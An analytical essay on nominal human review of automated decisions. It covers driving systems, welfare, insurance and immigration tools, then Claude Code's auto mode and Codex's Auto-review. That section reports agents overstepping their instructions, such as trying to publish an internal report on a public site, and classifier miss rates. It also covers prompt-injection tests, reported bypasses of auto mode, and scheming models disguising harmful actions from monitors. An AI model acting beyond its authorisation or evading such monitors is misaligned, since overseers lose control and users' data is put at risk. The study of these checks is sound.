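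BMW seems to have dropped its Level 3 system mainly because of money. The system needed expensive laser sensors and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, it cost buyers €6,000, while the Level 2 package that replaces it should cost about €1,450. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW cites weak demand but is still developing the technology.

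Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered what the system offered customers, and that certifying Level 3 state by state in the US was complex. At the time, it was planning a faster version. But by November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, had said Mercedes would skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4 cars after 2030, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) reports.

None of these accounts mentions crashes, so the retreat is not evidence that Level 3 was dangerous. Few people used Level 3, and its low top speed limited the harm it could do. The retreat does show that the choice between a human supervisor and a better machine depends partly on who pays. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes would mainly need to add backup systems for steering, braking and power to turn its new Level 2 system into a Level 3 one. At Level 2, the driver serves as the backup at no cost to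 the manufacturer.

The change also shifts responsibility for accidents to the driver from Mercedes, which held it while Drive Pilot was in control. BMW's replacement lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the top speed of its Level 3 system, as long as they keep watching the road. Buyers get a more useful and much cheaper system, but the manufacturer now depends on the kind of attention that the Volvo and Tesla drivers failed to sustain, at speeds where a lapse does more damage. A driver who looks away may also become the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a lapse that the system's design encouraged.

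### Removing the supervisor from an unproven system

A less advanced company might see Waymo's success and remove its supervisors too. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. A supervisor on board might have realised that someone was under the car, but might not have reacted in time.

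Teoh and colleagues did not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, because only Waymo published the mileage they needed. They judged Cruise's cars to be possible or likely main contributors to 9 of 41 driverless crashes, a somewhat higher share than Waymo's, but the numbers are small. Removing the driver evidently did not protect Cruise from the kind of failure that ended Uber's programme, which had drivers on board.

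Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor, and in January 2026 it began to offer rides without one. Its record of driving without monitors is far smaller than Waymo's, and the IIHS study covers only the period before the service began. Tesla may have good private evidence that its cars are ready, but the case for removing its monitors has to rest on evidence about Tesla's own system rather than on Waymo's crash rate.

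The amount of driving needed depends on which crashes one wants to rule out. On the roads in the IIHS study, human drivers had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A company whose cars drove 740,000 miles without such a crash could be 95% confident that their crash rate was lower. A few million miles would be enough to judge a good system that had some crashes. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so the company would need about 136 million miles without one to reach the same confidence.

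Few companies can collect that much evidence before they remove their supervisors, because supervised miles do not show what the car would have done alone. They can start with a few cars on slow streets, publish the mileage with and without supervisors, and expand only while the crash rate stays low. A regulator could require this. US companies currently have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company's cars became more dangerous after it removed the supervisors.

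## Does token review of official and insurance decisions hide errors and shift blame?

The harm done by token reviewers is much harder to count in benefits and insurance decisions than in driving, although critics such as Green are mainly concerned with office decisions. Police and insurers usually learn of car crashes, but when a benefits office or health insurer wrongly turns someone down, often only that person finds out, and they may assume the decision was right.

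These critics claim that token reviewers miss errors, that officials adopt or keep faulty systems because they can point to a reviewer, and that the reviewer, or nobody, takes the blame when a system fails. Each claim needs its own evidence. A denial that a doctor signs in one second may still be correct, and an agency that uses a bad system with a reviewer might have used it without one.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

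The Polish employment offices where managers discouraged overrides had little help to give out. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on a job programme, while about 90% belonged to groups the law regarded as at greater risk. Access to these programmes depended on the category the algorithm assigned. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the algorithm shut out many people, who had no right of appeal.

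Clerks are often reported to have changed well under 1% of the algorithm's profiles, but a count of formal changes can miss much of what they did. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes some clerks who treated the computer's answer as final, others who used it as one part of a wider assessment, and a third group who adjusted the profile to suit what the job seeker expected. If a clerk did this by choosing which answers to enter, the records would show that the clerk agreed with the computer, even though the clerk had made the decision.

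It is also unclear how many profiles were wrong, so the Polish case can't show how many errors the clerks missed. The algorithm estimated a person's "employment potential", which was hard to check against later events. Someone might have stayed unemployed, for example, because the profile had kept them out of training.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the algorithm with the law it was meant to apply and found differences that affected people's social and employment rights. Many of these differences came from choices that the labour ministry and the employment services had made behind the scenes, whereas earlier research suggested that programmers would have made them. Local offices did not answer to the ministry, so it could not tell clerks whom to help, but it could develop the software they used. A job seeker dealt with a clerk who officially made the decision, and would have had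 no way of knowing that the ministry had already made much of it.

A later government withdrew the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that it violated data protection standards. The ruling was procedural, so it did not settle whether the offices had put anyone in the wrong group.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to review claims. In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2023, patients allege that Cigna's doctors used it to deny thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). They say state law required Cigna to examine each claim individually.

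Press reports in 2023 put the average review at about 1.2 seconds. At that speed, a doctor could deny 3,000 claims an hour but would not have time to read any of the files. No court has yet confirmed the figure, and it does not show how often the doctors disagreed with the software.

It also does not show how many denials were wrong, since a patient may not be entitled to the money even if nobody read the file. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the lawsuit go ahead but dismissed the six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he found none of them had alleged enough facts, though he allowed them to try again.

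InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim PxDx had denied their treatment. According to Cigna, PxDx had not handled their claims. If patients cannot tell whether a doctor considered their case or merely signed it, they will have trouble challenging token review even when it has harmed them.

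Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026. *Joint Stipulation* (2026) contains a timetable, proposed by both sides, for arguing until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed on behalf of a class of customers. The trial is set for November 2027. Better evidence about the doctors' work may emerge, because Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

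If the plaintiffs are right about the facts and the law, Cigna could not lawfully have denied these claims with software alone, and the doctors' signatures made bulk denials look lawful. Removing the doctors without replacing them would then have forced Cigna to stop the bulk denials or break the law openly. This is the clearest way a nominal check can be worse than none, but so far it is only an allegation.

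### Reviews of immigration tags

The UK Home Office makes some people on immigration bail wear a GPS ankle tag and reviews their cases every three months. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) use documents released under freedom-of-information law to describe a tool the Home Office has used in these reviews.

A caseworker enters details such as the person's offences and any missed appointments. The tool calculates a harm score, which sets the minimum time the person must wear the tag. It also recommends either keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker, which requires a fingerprint several times a day. The caseworker can accept or reject the recommendation but, according to Privacy International, cannot change the harm score or move someone to the handheld tracker before the minimum time is up.

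The tool never recommends ending the monitoring. When it recommends a handheld tracker, it also supplies the caseworker's reasons, including the words "I have decided it is proportionate". Other officials then check the decision. As Privacy International reads the training materials, these officials can send back a decision to relax the monitoring but only give feedback on a decision to keep the tag. If so, the check could correct decisions that are too lenient but not those that are too strict.

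The Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, a period when it says it used the tool in every case. It ended monitoring in 0.9% of them, or about 16. Privacy International takes this as evidence that the human review was defective.

The figure is not an override rate, because it leaves out cases where a caseworker rejected advice to keep an ankle tag and chose the handheld tracker instead. It also doesn't show how many of the other 1,752 people should have been free of monitoring. The Home Office ended monitoring for about 16 people, so caseworkers must have had some way to do this, perhaps through the rejection screen, which the Home Office redacted. Privacy International is a campaign group making a complaint, and much of its case depends on what the training materials leave out.

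Still, the design matters because, according to a High Court judgment cited by Privacy International, the quarterly reviews are how the Home Office meets its duty not to tag people when that would be impractical or would breach their human rights. If the form steers caseworkers away from that question, the Home Office can keep tagging people based on reviews in which caseworkers seldom consider it. The Home Office also told tag wearers that the reviews involved no automated decision-making. Anyone who believed this would have had little reason to ask for their harm score.

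The Home Office's other immigration tool, IPIC, makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. Caseworkers must give a reason only when they reject one, and under several of its rules they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. An internal evaluation found that staff accepted more recommendations than under earlier systems, but the published summary gives no rate, and the recommendations may have been better. The Home Office could test whether the extra work of rejecting matters by requiring a reason for either decision in a random half of cases. If acceptances fell sharply in that half, staff had been accepting recommendations partly to avoid writing a reason.

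### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Since April 2026, all Home Office asylum caseworkers have had a language-model tool that summarises asylum interviews. A Home Office pilot had found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and staff removed these from the trial. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed.

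That is a fault rate of 22%. The checkers may not have used the same standard as in the pilot, and some of the faults may have been minor. But if the rate is typical, caseworkers would have to catch about three-fifths of the faulty summaries just to reduce the share of all summaries with undetected faults to 9%. They can catch faults only by checking the transcript, and the more often they do that, the less time the summaries save. Applicants could help because they know what they said, but the Home Office doesn't tell them about the summary or show it to them.

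The Home Office promises in its general privacy notice that a trained officer or caseworker will always take "complex or adverse decisions". Even if this is true of every asylum case, it may offer little protection, because an officer who relies on a faulty summary will decide on the wrong facts. Nothing published so far shows how many asylum decisions went wrong for this reason.

### Michigan and Robodebt

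Other governments have reduced the human role, sometimes with terrible results. Defenders of human review often cite Michigan, where 93% of the unemployment agency's automated fraud findings were reportedly wrong, compared with 44% of those that involved staff.

These percentages are shares of the fraud findings that the agency actually made. They leave out the accusations that staff dismissed, so they don't show that staff prevented about half of the errors. Suppose both groups started out alike, with 93 false accusations and seven true ones in every 100. If staff dismissed only false accusations, they would have had to dismiss about 87 of the 93 to bring the false share of the remaining findings down to 44%. That catch rate of 94% would be higher than in almost any of the experiments on human review, yet 44% of the findings that this agency's staff took part in were still false.

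More probably, the two groups of cases differed from the start. Staff may have dealt mainly with people who had replied to the agency's questions, while the program decided against those who had not. In an invented example, 95% of accusations are false when the person had not replied and 40% when they had. If 96% of the automated cases and 7% of the cases staff handled involved no reply, the error rates would be about 93% and 44% even if staff had corrected nothing. The comparison therefore cannot measure what the staff contributed. To measure that, the agency would have had to assign similar cases to the two routes at random.

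The 44% figure is much better evidence that reviewers missed errors, because a person took some part in those cases and nearly half of the people the agency found guilty had done nothing wrong. But that part may have been anything from reading the whole file to posting a letter.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government reduced the manual work of checking whether welfare recipients owed money. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered a whole year, so the system often divided the yearly figure evenly among the fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and correctly claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work. The government then expected them to prove that they didn't owe the money.

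Before Robodebt, staff looked for evidence of actual earnings, for example from employers. A reviewer could have found the mistake by looking at a payslip, but one who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the false debt. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence for keeping people who gather facts, but weak evidence for keeping those who approve results. The scheme reduced real checks and also included nominal ones, since many staff processed the notices without proper review.

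### An assessor who may not disagree

A newer Australian system keeps human assessors but does not let them override its algorithm. Assessors interview older people who need help at home and enter the results in the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithm sets each person's level of support. Early guidance had promised that assessors could override it. The government dropped the override before the tool became mandatory in November 2025, and had never tried out the final algorithm, according to HelloCare (2026).

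Officials called assessment delegates still formally decide each person's level, but they must use the methods that the rules prescribe, according to internal talking points from Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026). At a Senate inquiry, independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*).

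Since the change, people have requested 989 reviews of the tool's decisions, compared with 170 under the previous arrangements in all of the 2024–25 financial year. Aged Care Guide gives some of the outcomes. Of the decisions they ruled on in substance, reviewers upheld 92 and changed or set aside 132 (59%). Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

People who ask for a review are more likely to have a good case, so the error rate for all decisions is presumably far lower. A new law and heavy press coverage may also have encouraged requests. But some older people got too little help, at least until a reviewer stepped in, and assessors who saw the problem at the first interview had no power to fix it. We cannot tell from the figures how many of those mistakes the assessors would have caught.

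The government has since let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, though they still may not overrule the result. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* calls this a workaround. The change may also hide disagreement between assessors and the algorithm. An assessor who thinks the algorithm has got someone wrong can correct a genuine mistake in the answers, but might also be tempted to change accurate answers until the algorithm gives the level the assessor thinks is right, much as some Polish clerks adjusted profiles. The department would then have records in which assessors appear to agree with the algorithm, and false answers on which to base its next version.

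### Who took the blame

The cases support the three claims about token review to very different degrees:

| Case | Did reviewers let errors through? | Did a promised human role help to justify the system? | Who has answered for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Nobody established which profiles were wrong | Not shown | A tribunal ruling ended the system |
| Cigna | Alleged | Alleged | Cigna is defending two class actions |
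| Immigration tags | Not shown | Yes, in law | Nobody so far |
| Asylum summaries | Not shown | Possibly | Nobody so far |
| Michigan | Yes | Not shown | The state, which settled a class action |
| Robodebt | Yes | Not shown | The government, after court cases and a Royal Commission |
| Aged-care assessments | They had no power to correct results | Yes, in public statements | An Ombudsman is investigating |

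There is no good evidence that an individual reviewer became the main scapegoat in any of these cases. In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission directed its most serious criticism at ministers and senior officials. The Cigna plaintiffs have sued the company, not its doctors.

In other cases, blame has fallen on the people using the system. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, Green reports, the three companies behind the facial-recognition system immediately blamed the police officers who had used it. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. This fits Elish's expectation that moral crumple zones form mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. A wrongful arrest is a single event with an identifiable victim and detective, whereas thousands of wrong debt notices are handled by many people and can't be explained by any one person's approval.

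In bureaucracies, then, token review seems to spread responsibility around more than it shifts blame to the reviewer. A Polish clerk could say that the computer had chosen the profile, while the ministry could say that the clerk had made the decision. Both statements would have been partly true, but neither would have helped a job seeker find out why they could not get training. Answers came years after the harm began, from a tribunal in Poland and from courts and a public inquiry in Australia. A reviewer's approval may have lengthened that delay, but none of these cases has a comparison that would show by how much.

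### What records would show false assurance

The hardest claim to prove is that officials adopt or keep a faulty system because it has a reviewer, but public statements give some indication. In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked whether Australia's aged-care reforms were "robo aged care". The minister, Sam Rae, replied that the algorithm did not replace assessors' input but relied on it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Green reports that Austria's employment service similarly promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, then called its results a "second opinion" when people objected.

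Such statements show that officials use the human role to defend a system, but not that they would have abandoned the system without it. Ministers defend policies with whatever arguments they have, and the Australian government kept its tool after it was publicly known that assessors could not overrule it. Money may have mattered more, since the government decided to remove the override in the run-up to a budget.

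Court rulings are better evidence because judges have to give reasons. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores on the condition that they still used their own discretion. This is the best-documented case of human oversight helping to get a doubtful system accepted, though judges have the power and the time to disagree with a score.

Agencies rarely publish reasoning of this kind, but they often have it on file. The most useful documents would be:

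- **The original business case and risk assessment.** These might list human review as the remedy for a known fault, and show what share of errors the agency expected reviewers to catch.
- **Earlier versions of the proposal.** If officials rejected a fully automated system and then approved the same system with a reviewer, the reviewer probably made the difference.
- **Test plans before and after the agency added the reviewer.** Cancelled tests or a looser accuracy target would suggest that the agency was relying on the reviewer.
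- **Staffing records.** An agency may have approved a system on the assumption that reviewers would have ten minutes per case, then hired enough people for two.
- **Responses to bad results.** When an audit found errors, officials may have written that the system could stay in use because staff made the final decision.

The record of the decision to extend the asylum summary tool to all caseworkers after the pilot would be the key evidence of whether false assurance influenced it. Officials may have accepted a 9% fault rate because they expected caseworkers to read the transcripts, though they have not shown that this check works. Or they may have thought the faults were too minor to affect decisions, in which case false assurance played little part. The Home Office has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form.

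Recordings of reviewers at work can supplement these files. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high or low ones. They justified departing from a score by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the family's past. Approval rates would not have revealed this, but a manager who had promised that staff would weigh every score could have learned from the transcripts that they weighed only some.

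An agency could also create the missing evidence before it adopts a system. Officials would write down the highest error rate they would accept from the system without a reviewer, and the highest they would accept with one. Suppose they answer 1% and 5%. They are then implicitly assuming that the reviewer will catch 80% of errors. If a later test with planted errors shows that the reviewer catches only 30%, up to 3.5% of decisions could be wrong and still get through, which is more than the 1% the agency had said in writing it would accept from the system alone.

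## Can an automated check replace the person who approves an AI agent's actions?

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code on several plans after the study in which people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. This is the clearest recent case of a company deliberately removing a nominal reviewer and publishing its evidence.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system), so developers couldn't start a long task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Users could avoid the requests by writing rules that approved whole classes of commands in advance. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, often one so broad that almost any command could run without approval.

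Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, assigns approval to a second AI model, the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, as do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later. The classifier checks most other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.

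The classifier has to judge both what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the agent is not allowed to delete branches on a shared server, because the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

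On 14 August, auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the normal starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

### One dangerous command per session

The 13.6% catch rate comes from a study of 1,053 professional testers working in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers refused it. The classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

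The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who answered fastest.

The study also shows that a person would add little to the classifier. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone, and would have interrupted the user at every step.

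However, the testers had no project of their own at stake. Some may have seen that the command was dangerous and approved it because nothing in the test environment mattered to them. A developer who could lose a week's work might check more carefully. But people also tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and some developers answer hundreds of requests a day. The study also leaves out how many safe commands the testers refused.

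People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

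These participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The requests described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were overreach. Some participants may have wanted the $12 insurance, in which case approving it wasn't a mistake. But the result suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, which is lower than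 expected if nearly half of them had read every request carefully. Either the two groups differed or people overestimate how carefully they read.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. It used a model to rate how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

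These users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been more skilled or may have used it for safer work.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when it isn't. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. A better comparison would give the share of all sessions that did serious harm, for similar users and tasks.

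Reports of damage show how manual approval fails in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted without asking for approval, for instance because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the user saw an approval request that didn't make clear how the action would affect their files. A more attentive user might not have prevented the damage in those 31 cases. The reports also don't show how often review worked, because people seldom report cases where it prevented damage.

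### How much the classifier misses

In March, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond its instructions.

The classifier would have let through about nine of the 52 actions, but with so few cases, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had noticed some of these actions in time. Anthropic said that auto mode greatly improves on running with no checks, but is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

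An independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions the user had not authorised, partly because more than a third of all actions never reached its classifier. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the rest.

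Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose difficult tasks. They tested the system in its first weeks, and Anthropic has changed it since. They also didn't have people review the same actions, so the test can't show whether manual approval would have done better. It might have, because the hard part was working out what the user wanted, which a real user already knows.

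| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks, Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers, Anthropic | 11% |
| Real actions that exceeded instructions, Anthropic | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, Ji and colleagues | 81% |

Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the system by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so the company had not merely patched the examples it had seen.

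Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the agent reads. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or fewer than one in 720. The models resisted almost every attack on their own, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the classifier added.

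Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes attacks, reported by an independent researcher later in August, that succeeded in 60% to 80% of five runs each. That is too few runs to estimate a general success rate, but enough to show that zero successes in a commissioned test didn't mean the problem was solved. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval doesn't work, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation that it resists attack.

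Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because auto mode makes models built for long tasks more useful. It reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These users chose the mode too, so some of that difference may have existed before they adopted it. Anthropic's interest is a reason to give extra weight to tests it didn't design or pay for, but it doesn't make the company's own figures wrong, and some of the figures it published count against auto mode.

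Agents that work unattended for longer also have more opportunities to do damage. By the break-even arithmetic, after a switch from a 13.6% catch rate to 89%, agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions before more got through than under the old rate. If the classifier caught only 19%, as in the test with ambiguous tasks, an increase of about 7% would be enough. A user who starts giving the agent vaguer and riskier jobs because auto mode seems safe could quickly exceed that.

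### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI introduced a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It used to ask the user whenever it needed to exceed those limits. Under Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to allow this. The sandbox's limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

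*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to a reviewing agent, which approved 713. Codex, the agent under review, found a safer alternative to four of the seven denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have required 720 interruptions.

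The reviewing agent approves about 99% of requests, but in a test it correctly denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour. Manual approval in Codex had led some users to switch off the limits or approve far too much in advance. Removing requests for manual approval can make people safer if they leave the sandbox on as a result.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system doesn't guarantee security, and they don't present it as a defence against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. A person who sees only the request would often have the same difficulty.

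### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

Auto mode removed the routine approval of single actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also discourages the agent from stopping to ask clarifying questions, although the agent still asks when the user's instructions call for it. This second change has attracted less attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had called such stops an important kind of oversight, and found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

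Users can still set limits in advance by writing rules that forbid certain actions or always require approval, and these rules apply in auto mode. They can also tell the agent "don't push" (that is, don't send code to the shared server), and the classifier will treat this as a reason to block a push. But that instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule instead for anyone who needs a guarantee.

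People who have the power to set limits may not use it. A second group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, less than the group that was asked to approve every action. Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison, but participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach that got through.

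Another group had a model review each action first. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the task required. That supports Anthropic's decision to return most blocked actions to the agent instead of the user. It also raises a doubt about Claude Code's fallback, which after repeated blocks asks the person whose approvals the classifier was meant to replace. A single approval then turns auto mode back on. These requests are rarer than the ones the classifier replaced, which may help people take them seriously, but nobody has published a catch rate for them.

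Users can still ask for a plan and approve it before the agent begins. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes the whole approach, and the user knows what they want to achieve. That may be partly why users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. Anthropic would have to plant dangerous steps in plans to measure how many of them users catch. Even a perfect review of the plan would miss what the agent improvises later, such as publishing a report on a public website after the internal upload failed.

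Users can also still interrupt the agent, and experienced users do so more often. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. The Decoder instead emphasises that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

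The reasons for interrupting are only weak evidence that users catch dangers. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm was not among the common reasons, though some corrections may have prevented it. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. Nuro, a self-driving company, leaves agents running overnight in auto mode and reviews the finished code in the morning, so overnight its staff can interrupt the agents in principle but not in practice. The morning review can catch bad code before anyone uses it, but it can't recover data that an agent has leaked.

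For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves. This is compatible with removing the other approval requests, because a few important reviews a week are unlikely to cause approval fatigue. But the user has to recognise which tasks are high-stakes before the agent starts, and an unexpected step can make an ordinary task dangerous.

### When the agent and its checker make the same mistake

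The classifier is also a Claude model, so it may have the same blind spots as the agent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The agent had presumably made much the same mistake, or it would not have tried the action.

Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the classifier so that a bad argument in them can't lead it to approve an action. Both models can still make the same mistake independently.

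Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this problem by having pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each of two models accepts 30% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 9% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 16.6%, so their agreement would be much less reassuring than if their errors were independent.

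A company should worry more about how accurate its checker is than about whether it comes from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families. Using one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. In the example, that difference would lower the share of false claims that both models accept from 16.6% to 14.5%, whereas a checker from the same family that accepted only 15% of false claims would lower it to 10.4%. In their data, the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was almost the same within families (9.8%) as between them (8.9%), and with another method of reading the models it was slightly lower within families.

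These models judged fixed statements, whereas auto mode has one model judge what another is about to do. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may overlap more in that situation. They also found that some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", both have made a mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, they look like two models that agree on the truth, though a test with known answers would still expose the error.

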